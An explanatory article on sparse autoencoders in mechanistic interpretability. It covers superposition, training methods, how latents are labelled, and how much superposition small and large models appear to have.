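# Sparse autoencoders as maps of a model's concepts, and how far to trust them on small models

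## Concepts, neurons and the idea of superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of another neural network. It represents that activity using a few parts from a very long list, and researchers hope that each part stands for one concept the other network uses. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what AI models do by studying their internal workings. How far to trust its results depends on how the network being studied stores its concepts, which may differ between small and large networks.

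### Activations, and what a map of them is for

A neural network processes its input in layers. A language model's input is text, cut into words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each word or piece, called that layer's activation. The length of the list is the layer's dimension, and each entry is the output of one unit, called a neuron. An activation with two entries can be drawn as a point on paper, with one neuron giving the horizontal position and the other the vertical. An activation with 768 entries is a point in a space with 768 axes, where lengths and angles work as they do on paper. The network under study is called the subject model, to distinguish it from the autoencoder that researchers train on it.

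All of this arithmetic is open to inspection. But according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, people understand each operation exactly and still do not understand why the operations together produce the behaviour they see. That makes faults hard to diagnose, fix or rule out.

A map that lists the subject model's concepts and locates each one in the activation would help people understand the model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that such understanding will let people monitor a model for reasoning tied to dangerous behaviour, change how it acts, predict what it will do in new situations and extract knowledge that humans lack. An auditor who already knows what to look for can often manage without a map, since a few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit a simple detector for one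 concept. The map is most useful for concepts that nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the design behind most current language models) that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which work with waves, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

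Another use is steering, which means strengthening or weakening a concept inside the model to change its output. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic boosted the part of its model Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then brought the bridge into its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the boost.

### Why single neurons disappointed

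The easiest map to make would be a list of neurons. Researchers show the model many inputs, note which ones give a neuron a high value, and write down what those inputs have in common. This sometimes works well in the early layers of image models, where some neurons detect curves. It worked badly in deeper layers and in language models generally. A standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 the researcher Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

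That evidence is now in dispute. The older argument that the cat-and-car neuron responds to two unrelated things rested partly on a test that *What are polysemantic neurons* describes. If the neuron tracked one unifying concept, such as sleekness, then other sleek things like snakes and ferrets should activate it too. Researchers generated many images that activated neurons of this kind and found only cats and cars. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the startup Goodfire, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neuron detects pointed shapes. It fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann or a snail. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

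For Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, the essay's preliminary estimate is about 90%, counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading this as a like-for-like jump from 1.7%. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Both sides have a point about method, because failing to find a common thread rules out only the threads that somebody tried, and a loose enough description will fit almost any neuron.

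Sparse autoencoders grew out of the gloomier reading, in which neurons are the wrong unit.

### Directions in place of neurons

The usual remedy keeps the hope of one concept per part and gives up the neuron as the part. It needs two assumptions.

The first is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that this direction need not run along any neuron's axis. A property of the input that the subject model itself represents is a feature, whether or not anyone has found it. Write f₁ for the direction of the first feature, an arrow of length one, and a₁ for how strongly that feature is present on the current input. The activation x is then roughly a sum:

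x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version says that all concepts work this way, and the weak version says that some do. The weak version has good support, because simple linear detectors find many concepts and adding a direction to an activation often shifts behaviour as expected. The strong version looks false. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* collects cases in which the days of the week and the months lie around a loop and the years of history lie along a curve. A loop needs at least two dimensions, so no single direction captures Tuesday's place between Monday and Wednesday.

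The second assumption is that n, the number of features, exceeds d, the dimension. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines this as superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Any further features must take directions that overlap with the rest, so a reading along one direction picks up a little of the others. Older tools such as principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, cannot recover all the features because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, they cannot return more directions than there are dimensions.

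### Five features on two neurons

A drawing helps to show why overlap between features need not be ruinous. Five arrows of length one, labelled A to E in order, run from the centre of a sheet of paper to the corners of a regular pentagon. The sheet represents the activation space of two neurons, and each arrow represents a feature. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, and arrows two steps apart are at 144 degrees. Projecting the activation onto a feature's arrow gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present.

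If only A is active, with strength 1, the reading along A is 1. The readings along B and E are cos 72°, or 0.31, and those along C and D are cos 144°, or −0.81. The two readings of 0.31 are the only false positives. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves only A, so the two neurons have carried five features without confusion. Many networks can do this because they contain a unit called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training can set the amount subtracted beforehand.

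When A and C are active together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along B. The reading along B is 0.62, while A and C each read 0.19. After the subtraction only B remains, so the rest of the network receives a concept that was never in the input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same mistake with words, where "dog" and "heart" together are read as "apple". If all five features are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present.

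The damage therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 2% of inputs. If each is present on half of inputs, that rises to 81%.

Training follows this arithmetic, at least in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. One of these had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important, at right angles, when the features were dense, but stored extra ones with some overlap when they were sparse. A space with hundreds of dimensions can hold far more features with only slight overlap, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

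### How many features, and how many at once

The pentagon involves two quantities that discussions of superposition often conflate. One is the number of features relative to dimensions, which determines whether there is superposition. The other is the number of features active on a typical input, which determines whether the code is sparse (a few are active) or dense (a large share are). The two can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

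| | Sparse: few features active at once | Dense: a large share active at once |
|---|---|---|
| **No more features than dimensions** | Every feature can have its own perpendicular direction, and most are silent on a given input | Every feature can have its own perpendicular direction, and each activation blends many of them |
| **More features than dimensions** | Directions overlap but features seldom collide; sparse autoencoders were built for this | Directions overlap and features collide constantly, so readings are unreliable |

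Sparse autoencoders are designed for subject models in the lower left cell. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a set of directions called its dictionary. The dictionary has more directions than the activations have dimensions because designers expect more features than dimensions. Training favours using few directions at a time because designers expect few features to be present at once. Neither expectation holds for a subject model in the upper right cell, such as a network that tracks a handful of continuous quantities, like the position and speed of an object, on every input.

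In the upper left cell, only the expectation about numbers fails, and the method may still work well. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition. Sensible-looking results from an autoencoder are therefore weak evidence that the subject model was in superposition.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains why the lower right cell should be nearly empty. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, separates two ideas that people lump together when they call a code "distributed". Composition means describing a thing by several independent features at once. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons. Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons that are either on or off represent four shapes, each in four colours. A purely local code uses sixteen neurons, one for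 each coloured shape. A compositional code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a green square switches on two of them. A code with maximum superposition needs only four, because four neurons have sixteen possible patterns and each coloured shape can be given one arbitrarily. However, a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of those four can no longer pick out most colours or shapes.

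Composition and superposition compete for a layer's activation patterns. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. Features that never occur together need only one pattern each, so the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ of them. Real features tend to lie between these extremes. If at most two of 100 features are ever present at once, there are 5,051 possible combinations, which thirteen neurons can cover with their 8,192 patterns. Even with enough patterns, recovering the features still takes a nonlinear step such as the subtraction in the pentagon.

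In the discussion of sparse autoencoders, "sparse" and "dense" refer to how many features are active, not how many neurons, so an activation with no zero entries can still be a sparse code. People sometimes call the four-neuron code dense because many of its neurons are on at once. Counted in features, it is as sparse as a code can be, since exactly one of the sixteen coloured shapes is present at a time.

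### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons led researchers to the idea of superposition, but they do not establish it, because they can also occur without it. For example, two neurons might represent only two features, with directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. One feature raises both neurons, and the other raises the first and lowers the second. The first neuron responds to two unrelated things and looks polysemantic, yet rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features completely. Nothing discourages such a tilt in some parts of a transformer. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no operation that singles out individual axes, so Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for layers that do have one.

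Tilted features can also occur in those layers. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though features did not outnumber neurons. In an essay, Cammarata proposes another route, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and picks up related ones during training. In an example that thezvi quotes, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Counting a subject model's polysemantic neurons will not show which cell of the table the model belongs in.

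### What counts as small and large

The cell may change with the size of the network, and "small" covers networks that have little in common. In a toy network, the researcher writes the features by hand, as Elhage and colleagues did, and so knows what they are and can set their density. A small transformer trained for one task learns its own features, but from narrow data. The modular-addition model, for example, computes waves from its input numbers that are almost never exactly zero, which suggests a dense code with few features. A small language model, with up to about one billion parameters, processes ordinary text full of names, idioms and scraps of code, each of them rare. Such text favours a sparse code, and the model has comparatively few dimensions to hold it.

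A large model here means a language model with tens of billions of parameters or more, such as Qwen3-32B. GPT-2 XL falls between the classes. A finding about one class may not hold for another, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" which of their toy results generalise to real networks.

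## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and how its parts get their meanings

Dictionary learning is the problem of finding a set of directions such that each signal can be rebuilt from only a few of them. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers were working on it in the 1990s, using photographs and other signals instead of a language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a fast, approximate way to solve it.

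Two papers made the method widely known in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied it to two small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from Anthropic, applied it to an even smaller model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The model was weak even then, but the paper documents every step, so it serves as the worked example here.

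### From an activation to its copy

The first step is to collect activations. Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer over 40 million passages from a public text collection and recorded the outputs of the 512 neurons at 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage. They shuffled the recordings and trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of them. The transformer does not change throughout. The choice of layer and text limits the map, because a feature that sits in another layer, or that the text never triggers, cannot appear on it.

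The second step is to encode. Each latent computes one number from the activation x:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ)

Here c is a learned centre, which the autoencoder subtracts from every activation. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which measures the activation along the direction eᵢ. The number bᵢ shifts that measurement up or down, and the ReLU works as it did in the pentagon example. Training sets the directions and the shifts.

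The third step is to decode, which means rebuilding the activation from the latents that are not zero:

x̂ = c + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

The directions w₁ to w_M make up the dictionary, and M is its width. Each latent has one direction that it reads along and another that it writes. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be the same. Bricken and colleagues let them differ and found that latents with similar writing directions had reading directions that were further apart, which kept one latent from firing on the other's input.

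The last step is to compare the copy with the original and adjust all the weights to lower a score, the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error, here the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total activity of the latents multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues repeated the adjustment a million times, using 8,192 activations each time.

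Without the penalty, the task would have no unique answer, because infinitely many combinations of the 4,096 latents can reconstruct the same activation of 512 neurons. The penalty narrows the choice by favoring combinations with few active latents. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable, so the encoder approximates it in one pass. Bricken and colleagues saw some merit in this limitation, because a more powerful search might extract information from the activation that the transformer's own layers, which are about as simple as the encoder, could not access.

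Training must also hold each dictionary direction wᵢ at length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty, which depends on the size of the latents' values, without becoming any sparser. Halving every zᵢ and doubling every wᵢ would halve the penalty but leave the copy and the number of active latents unchanged. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero, as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *Jumping Ahead* (2024).

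### Ways of forcing sparsity

Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents active on one input. But L0 is based on a count, so a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change it, and training can't use it to determine which way to adjust the weight. Training uses the L1 penalty instead because it changes smoothly with the weights and so provides that direction.

The L1 penalty also makes the latents' values too low. Suppose an activation consists of one feature at strength a, and a latent points exactly along it. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value and λ is the weight of the penalty. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so with λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 1 gives a value of 0.8, and any feature of strength 0.2 or less gives zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found this shrinkage in practice in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They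 froze the dictionary and the choice of active latents, then looked for the values that gave the best copy of the activation. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, these values were on average higher than the ones the encoder had produced.

Their alternative, TopK, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error and L0 equals k by construction. But a token carrying almost no information gets as many latents as a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary by pooling the readings from a batch of n activations and keeping the n × k largest. One autoencoder trained this way used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, the autoencoder instead keeps readings above a fixed threshold, so the result for one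 input does not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

JumpReLU, the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets readings below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In the pentagon example, subtracting 0.31 from every reading removed the false signals along B and E, but it also cut the true reading along A from 1 to 0.69. A threshold just above 0.31 removes the same false signals and leaves A at 1. The loss penalizes L0 directly, and training uses an approximate slope to adjust the thresholds.

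The Matryoshka design arranges the latents in ordered blocks and leaves the choice of sparsity rule open. The first block must reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two blocks must do so together, and so on up to the full dictionary. This is meant to prevent a fault called absorption. Because every comma is a punctuation mark, an autoencoder trained to use few latents can include "punctuation" in its comma latent and activate one latent where two would be accurate. Its punctuation latent then stays inactive on commas, so anyone using it to detect punctuation will miss them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reproduces absorption in a toy model with known features and shows that the nested version avoids it, since the early blocks have to cover the general features without the specific ones. The design also reduced absorption substantially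 on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it does not completely fix the method's faults.

Each design commits the researcher to something before training starts.

| Design | What the researcher sets | What this presumes about the subject model |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | The price of activity; L0 follows from it | Total activity is a fair stand-in for the number of features present |
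| TopK | The number of active latents | Every activation contains the same number of features |
| BatchTopK | The average number of active latents | The number varies, around an average the researcher can guess |
| JumpReLU | The price of each active latent; L0 follows from it | Each feature has a level below which a reading is only noise |
| Matryoshka | The block sizes, plus one of the rules above | Features run from general to specific |

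*Priors in Time* (2025) points out that TopK and BatchTopK both assume activations are independent draws, although the words in a sentence depend on one another.

### Width, dead latents and the cost of sparsity

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072. They examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. In that dictionary, 168 latents were dead, meaning they never fired across 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

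A latent that outputs zero on every input stays dead because it gets no gradient from the loss. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by periodically resetting dead latents to point toward activations that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Latents that fire very rarely are also suspect. Neel Nanda, in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, repeated their experiment on another one-layer model and found that more than half of the latents hardly ever fired. Almost all of these had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret. The number of latents in a dictionary is therefore not an estimate of how many concepts a model has.

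For a given width, an autoencoder with fewer active latents (a lower L0) copies the subject model's activations less accurately. Cunningham and colleagues looked for an L0 below which the error rises sharply, which would have hinted at how many features the model uses at once. They found a smooth curve instead, and took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the correct one. The researcher therefore has to choose L0 on other grounds.

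Even a small reconstruction error can seriously harm the subject model's predictions if the missing information matters to them. Researchers check for this by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and running the rest of the model. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of the 70-million-parameter model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty.) Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary preserved 79% of the improvement that the layer of neurons made to the transformer's predictions, and that one with 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

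These percentages make the method look better than it is because the baseline is a model with the whole layer switched off, which is easy to beat. In informal experiments described in the paper, a new transformer trained with a much smaller layer reached similar percentages. The test does show that the dictionary as a whole preserves most of the layer's contribution to the model's performance, but it cannot show that any individual latent is a sensible unit.

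### Putting names to latents

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers run the subject model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the latent is most active, and look for what they share. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, the top passages for latent 3450 were in Arabic script.

Top passages alone can mislead, because many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one at their highest activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked the latent across its whole range of activations. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The share was 98% where it fired strongly but only 25% where it barely fired, so the label "Arabic script" describes its weak responses badly. The latent also missed some Arabic, including the prefix "al-", on which a different latent fired.

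One of the paper's authors rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings, on a scale up to 14, reflected how well an interpretation fitted at different levels of activity and whether it explained the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. The team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. The gap is large, but it rests on one rater and 162 latents and neurons in total.

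Nobody can read thousands of latents this way, so another language model now writes most labels. It is given passages marked with the latent's activity and writes a short explanation. A model given only the explanation then predicts the activity on new passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Anthropic's Claude scored markedly higher on latents than on neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a latent or neuron would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

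A label can sound convincing and still score poorly. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents of one dictionary with labels written by GPT-4. One of these labels, "Legal terms and court case references", scored only 0.19. Another, about actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so it did not help predict when the latent fired. High scores can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still scored well because the test seldom included other uses of the word. Bricken and colleagues found that latents from a transformer with randomly shuffled weights had a higher median score than those from the trained one, largely because many of them fired on a single token and were easy to describe.

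### Turning a latent up or down

A label describes when a latent fires, but not what changes in the subject model when the latent is removed, as Liu and Deng (2026) stress in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. Researchers test this by subtracting the latent's contribution, zᵢwᵢ, from the activation and letting the model continue. When Cunningham and colleagues did this to a latent that fired on apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely, as one would expect from a model completing "let's". Removing the Arabic latent made the one-layer transformer worse at predicting Arabic script. When researchers instead held a latent at a high value, the transformer produced text that matched the latent's label.

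If a latent's effect on the subject model fits its label, that is better evidence of what the latent means than the label alone. Bricken and colleagues explain that the autoencoder is trained without information about what the subject model does with an activation, so the training cannot have produced the fit.

Such effects also appear in models with about eight or nine billion parameters. Liu and Deng studied latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose directions pointed to a coherent group of tokens. They compared each with another latent from the same layer, matched for size and active at the same place. Removing the coherent latent had the larger effect on the predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs. But on average only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma models passed the test for coherence, and that share depends on the cut-off. The other latents may affect the model in ways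 that no list of tokens would reveal.

Interventions can also seem to confirm a wrong label. Suppose a latent's direction were the sum of two features, one for French text and one for recipes. Turning the latent up would produce French recipes, so the label "French recipes" would seem correct even though the subject model has no such feature. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether the concept disappears without the latent, whether the latent produces the concept by itself, and whether it affects anything else. This latent could pass all three checks if the test passages were all French recipes.

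### One concept or many

How specific the labels are depends on the dictionary's width, meaning its number of latents. In a dictionary with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. They found three with 4,096 latents and many more with 16,384. They called this "feature splitting".

Of the three latents, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit latent made the model less likely to predict another digit next. This is correct because two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token. The third latent puzzled the team until they decoded the strings and found that it fired on base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction people would be unlikely to look for.

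Other splits are less convincing. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different settings, such as physics or mathematics. The transformer might really store "the in physics" as one feature, which would allow sharper predictions about the next word than adding up separate contributions from "the" and "physics". But the dictionary would look much the same if the transformer stored the two separately and the autoencoder merged them because one active latent incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two. Bricken and colleagues thought the first explanation was probably true to some extent, but conceded that the L1 penalty may push too far towards sparsity.

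They also conjectured that splitting is harmless because a narrow dictionary summarizes the true features and a wider one fills in the detail. If so, the choice of width matters less than it seems. But the conjecture assumes that the finer latents are closer to the subject model's features, and the loss doesn't guarantee that.

### What the loss leaves out

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure the quality of a dictionary, but found nothing satisfactory. A low loss doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder that has unlimited latents but may use only one at a time. It could assign a separate latent to every possible activation and so copy each one perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its dictionary would have no structure.

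Training favors accurate reconstruction of each activation from a few latents. Neither term of the loss depends on the later layers of the subject model, so training does not reward a latent for matching a feature that the model uses. Any match depends on the model's own code being sparse, because then the description of an activation with the lowest loss is likely to be close to the one the model uses. When the code is dense, latents that stand for combinations of features may give a lower loss.

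## How much superposition small and large models have

Small language models seem to have plenty of superposition, at least where researchers have measured it, although many people expect small models to have little. That expectation may be right for a small transformer trained for one narrow task.

### When sharing a direction pays

Elhage and colleagues built their toy networks to find out when superposition lowers a network's error. Each input is a list of n invented features. A feature has strength zero with probability S, and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x into m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

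h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the m-dimensional space, and b holds a learned shift for each feature. Training lowers the average of

loss = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where the importance Iᵢ is a weight that the researchers assign to feature i. A sparse autoencoder attempts the reverse task. It starts from the compressed numbers and tries to recover the longer list.

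The simplest case has two features, A and B, and one dimension. Suppose each is active on a share p of inputs, independently of the other, and that A has importance 1 and B has importance I. The network could give the whole dimension to A and always output B's average value, p/2. Its expected loss would then be B's importance times its variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4).

A and B could instead share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h is A's strength minus B's. When only one is active, the network recovers it exactly, and the ReLU turns the other's negative reading into zero. When both are active, they partly cancel, and both outputs are too low by the strength of the weaker one. This happens on a fraction p² of inputs, so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6. For two equally important features, the losses compare as follows.

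| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Loss if the network drops B | Loss if A and B share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.068 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 75% | 0.109 | 0.188 |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss than using it for A alone when each feature is active on less than about 57% of inputs. If B is only a tenth as important as A, the threshold falls to 16%, because sharing also makes A less accurate whenever both features are active. These figures assume directions of length one and no shift when the features share, so a trained network can do slightly better. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying B's importance and the features' sparsity. The networks represented only A, both features or only B, and changed abruptly from one solution to another as these settings varied.

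The ReLU is essential. Without it, a network that shares the dimension would wrongly output −0.8 for B whenever A alone was active at 0.8. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

The table also explains what happens to dense features, which are active on most inputs. A dense feature usually collides with any other feature that shares its direction. The network therefore does best to give it its own dimension if it is important, and otherwise to leave it out and output its average, which is a fairly good guess for something nearly always present. This is why the toy network described earlier kept only its two most important features when all of them were dense.

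Density also affects how far a feature's direction is from the others. When five equally important features were each active on 5% of inputs, their directions in two dimensions formed the pentagon described earlier. When the researchers made one feature more common, the other four directions moved away from its direction. As they made it rarer, the other four moved closer, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

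Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features. The number of features learned per dimension depended on how sparse the features were. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number per dimension stayed the same. Adding more features to the input made little difference. These results hold only while there are far more features than dimensions, because overlap has no benefit in a network with enough dimensions for every useful feature.

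Training settings also matter, so two models of the same size, trained on the same data, could differ in how much superposition they have. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained similar networks, with 10 to 100 dimensions, on 1,000 features of unequal frequency. They varied the weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step. With strong decay, the networks stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions. When they reversed the rule, so that it pushed each feature's direction towards length one, the networks stored nearly all 1,000.

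### Two kinds of small model

A small transformer trained on one task may have little superposition because it has few features to represent. The modular-addition model needs a few waves, and a forecasting model may need little more than the level, trend and daily cycle of a series. Even a narrow network may have enough dimensions to give each of these its own. Such a model would belong in the top row of the earlier table, but its code could still be either sparse or dense.

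A small language model is trained on much the same text as a large one but has fewer dimensions to represent it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model with 768-dimensional activations has about 65 tokens per dimension, while one with 8,000 dimensions has about six. If both represent the same features, the small model must have more superposition.

But a small language model need not represent the same features as a large one. It could drop the rarer ones, as the toy networks do, or merge several into one coarser feature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports that image models merge features. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while separate neurons covered particular kinds in the larger ones. A small model that merged features this way would have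 coarser concepts without extra overlap between them.

### Tokens in open language models

Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Nobody has a list of the features in such models, so they used tokens as a substitute.

A language model's last matrix, the language-model head, turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is one token's direction. The researchers scaled every row to length one, computed the overlap between each pair of rows as the cosine of the angle between them, and averaged the squares of these overlaps over all pairs.

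They concluded that all the models are in strong superposition, meaning that they represent far more tokens than they have dimensions. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the width. The typical overlap is therefore about 0.036 at a width of 768, or an angle of roughly 88 degrees, and about 0.011 at a width of 8,000. The smaller models thus had more interference between tokens.

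This is good evidence against the idea that small language models avoid superposition, but part of the result follows from how the models are built. A language model must score every token in its vocabulary, and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has dimensions. Unless the model ignores most tokens, their directions have to overlap.

The 1/m pattern also says little about whether training arranged the directions carefully. Directions chosen at random have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m. The smallest average possible for ν directions is

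(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

which is almost the same number when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the minimum is 0.00128 and the random value is 0.00130. The measurement does show that the tokens are not heavily bunched together, since bunching would raise the average. It cannot distinguish a careful arrangement from a random one.

In Liu and colleagues' toy networks with strong superposition, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell at a similar rate, as 1/m to the power 0.91. This match supports their account but doesn't rule out others. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how depth contributes. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts the same 1/m pattern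 because a wider network averages out more noise.

Tokens are also a rough substitute for concepts. A model might represent "sarcasm" or "the second item in a list" without a token for either, so the number of tokens does not determine the number of features. The overlap between two directions does not show whether the code is sparse or dense, either.

The number of features a model could hold depends on how much they may overlap. The exponential growth described earlier assumes that a fixed amount of overlap is acceptable. If every pair must have the same overlap, and that overlap must be as small as possible, the limit is much lower, at most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions. That is 136 directions in 16 dimensions and about 295,000 in 768. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the number of well-separated features levelled off near this limit, and the rarer features had larger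 overlaps. Even a very narrow network therefore has room for superposition if its task involves enough features.

### A forecasting transformer

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, tested whether a model can do a narrow task without superposition. The model was PatchTST, a transformer that predicts how a series of numbers will continue. It cuts the series into short overlapping patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Yıldırım trained a separate copy for each of four forecasting distances on each of eight standard datasets, including weather, road traffic, electricity use and exchange rates.

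These networks had one layer and widths of 16 to 128. Their forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of the published three-layer version on weather and electricity, but less accurate on road traffic and some of the other data. A network only 16 numbers wide can do the task, which suggests that it has few concepts to store. Yıldırım also cites a linear model with roughly 10,000 parameters that matches PatchTST on such benchmarks.

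Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders on the neurons in each network's feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that computes a set of neurons from the residual stream and adds the result back. The number of neurons was twice the network's width, so it ranged from 32 to 256. For each network, Yıldırım trained autoencoders with half as many latents as neurons, the same number, and four times as many.

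The study looked for three signs of superposition. If the neurons held many compressed features, a larger dictionary should recover more of them and so preserve the forecasts better. Most of its extra latents should also be in use, and strengthening an important latent should noticeably change the forecast.

Yıldırım first replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's copy and measured the change in forecast error. On average, the results for the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214%. In the largest dictionary, 7% or less of the latents were dead on seven of the eight datasets, but on road traffic 55% to 66% were dead for three of the four forecasting distances. Yıldırım then multiplied the ten most active latents by five. The forecasts changed by about 0.031 on average and 0.061 at most, on data scaled to a standard deviation of one. Yıldırım concluded that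 the networks can forecast competitively without strong superposition, but did not claim that superposition was impossible in them.

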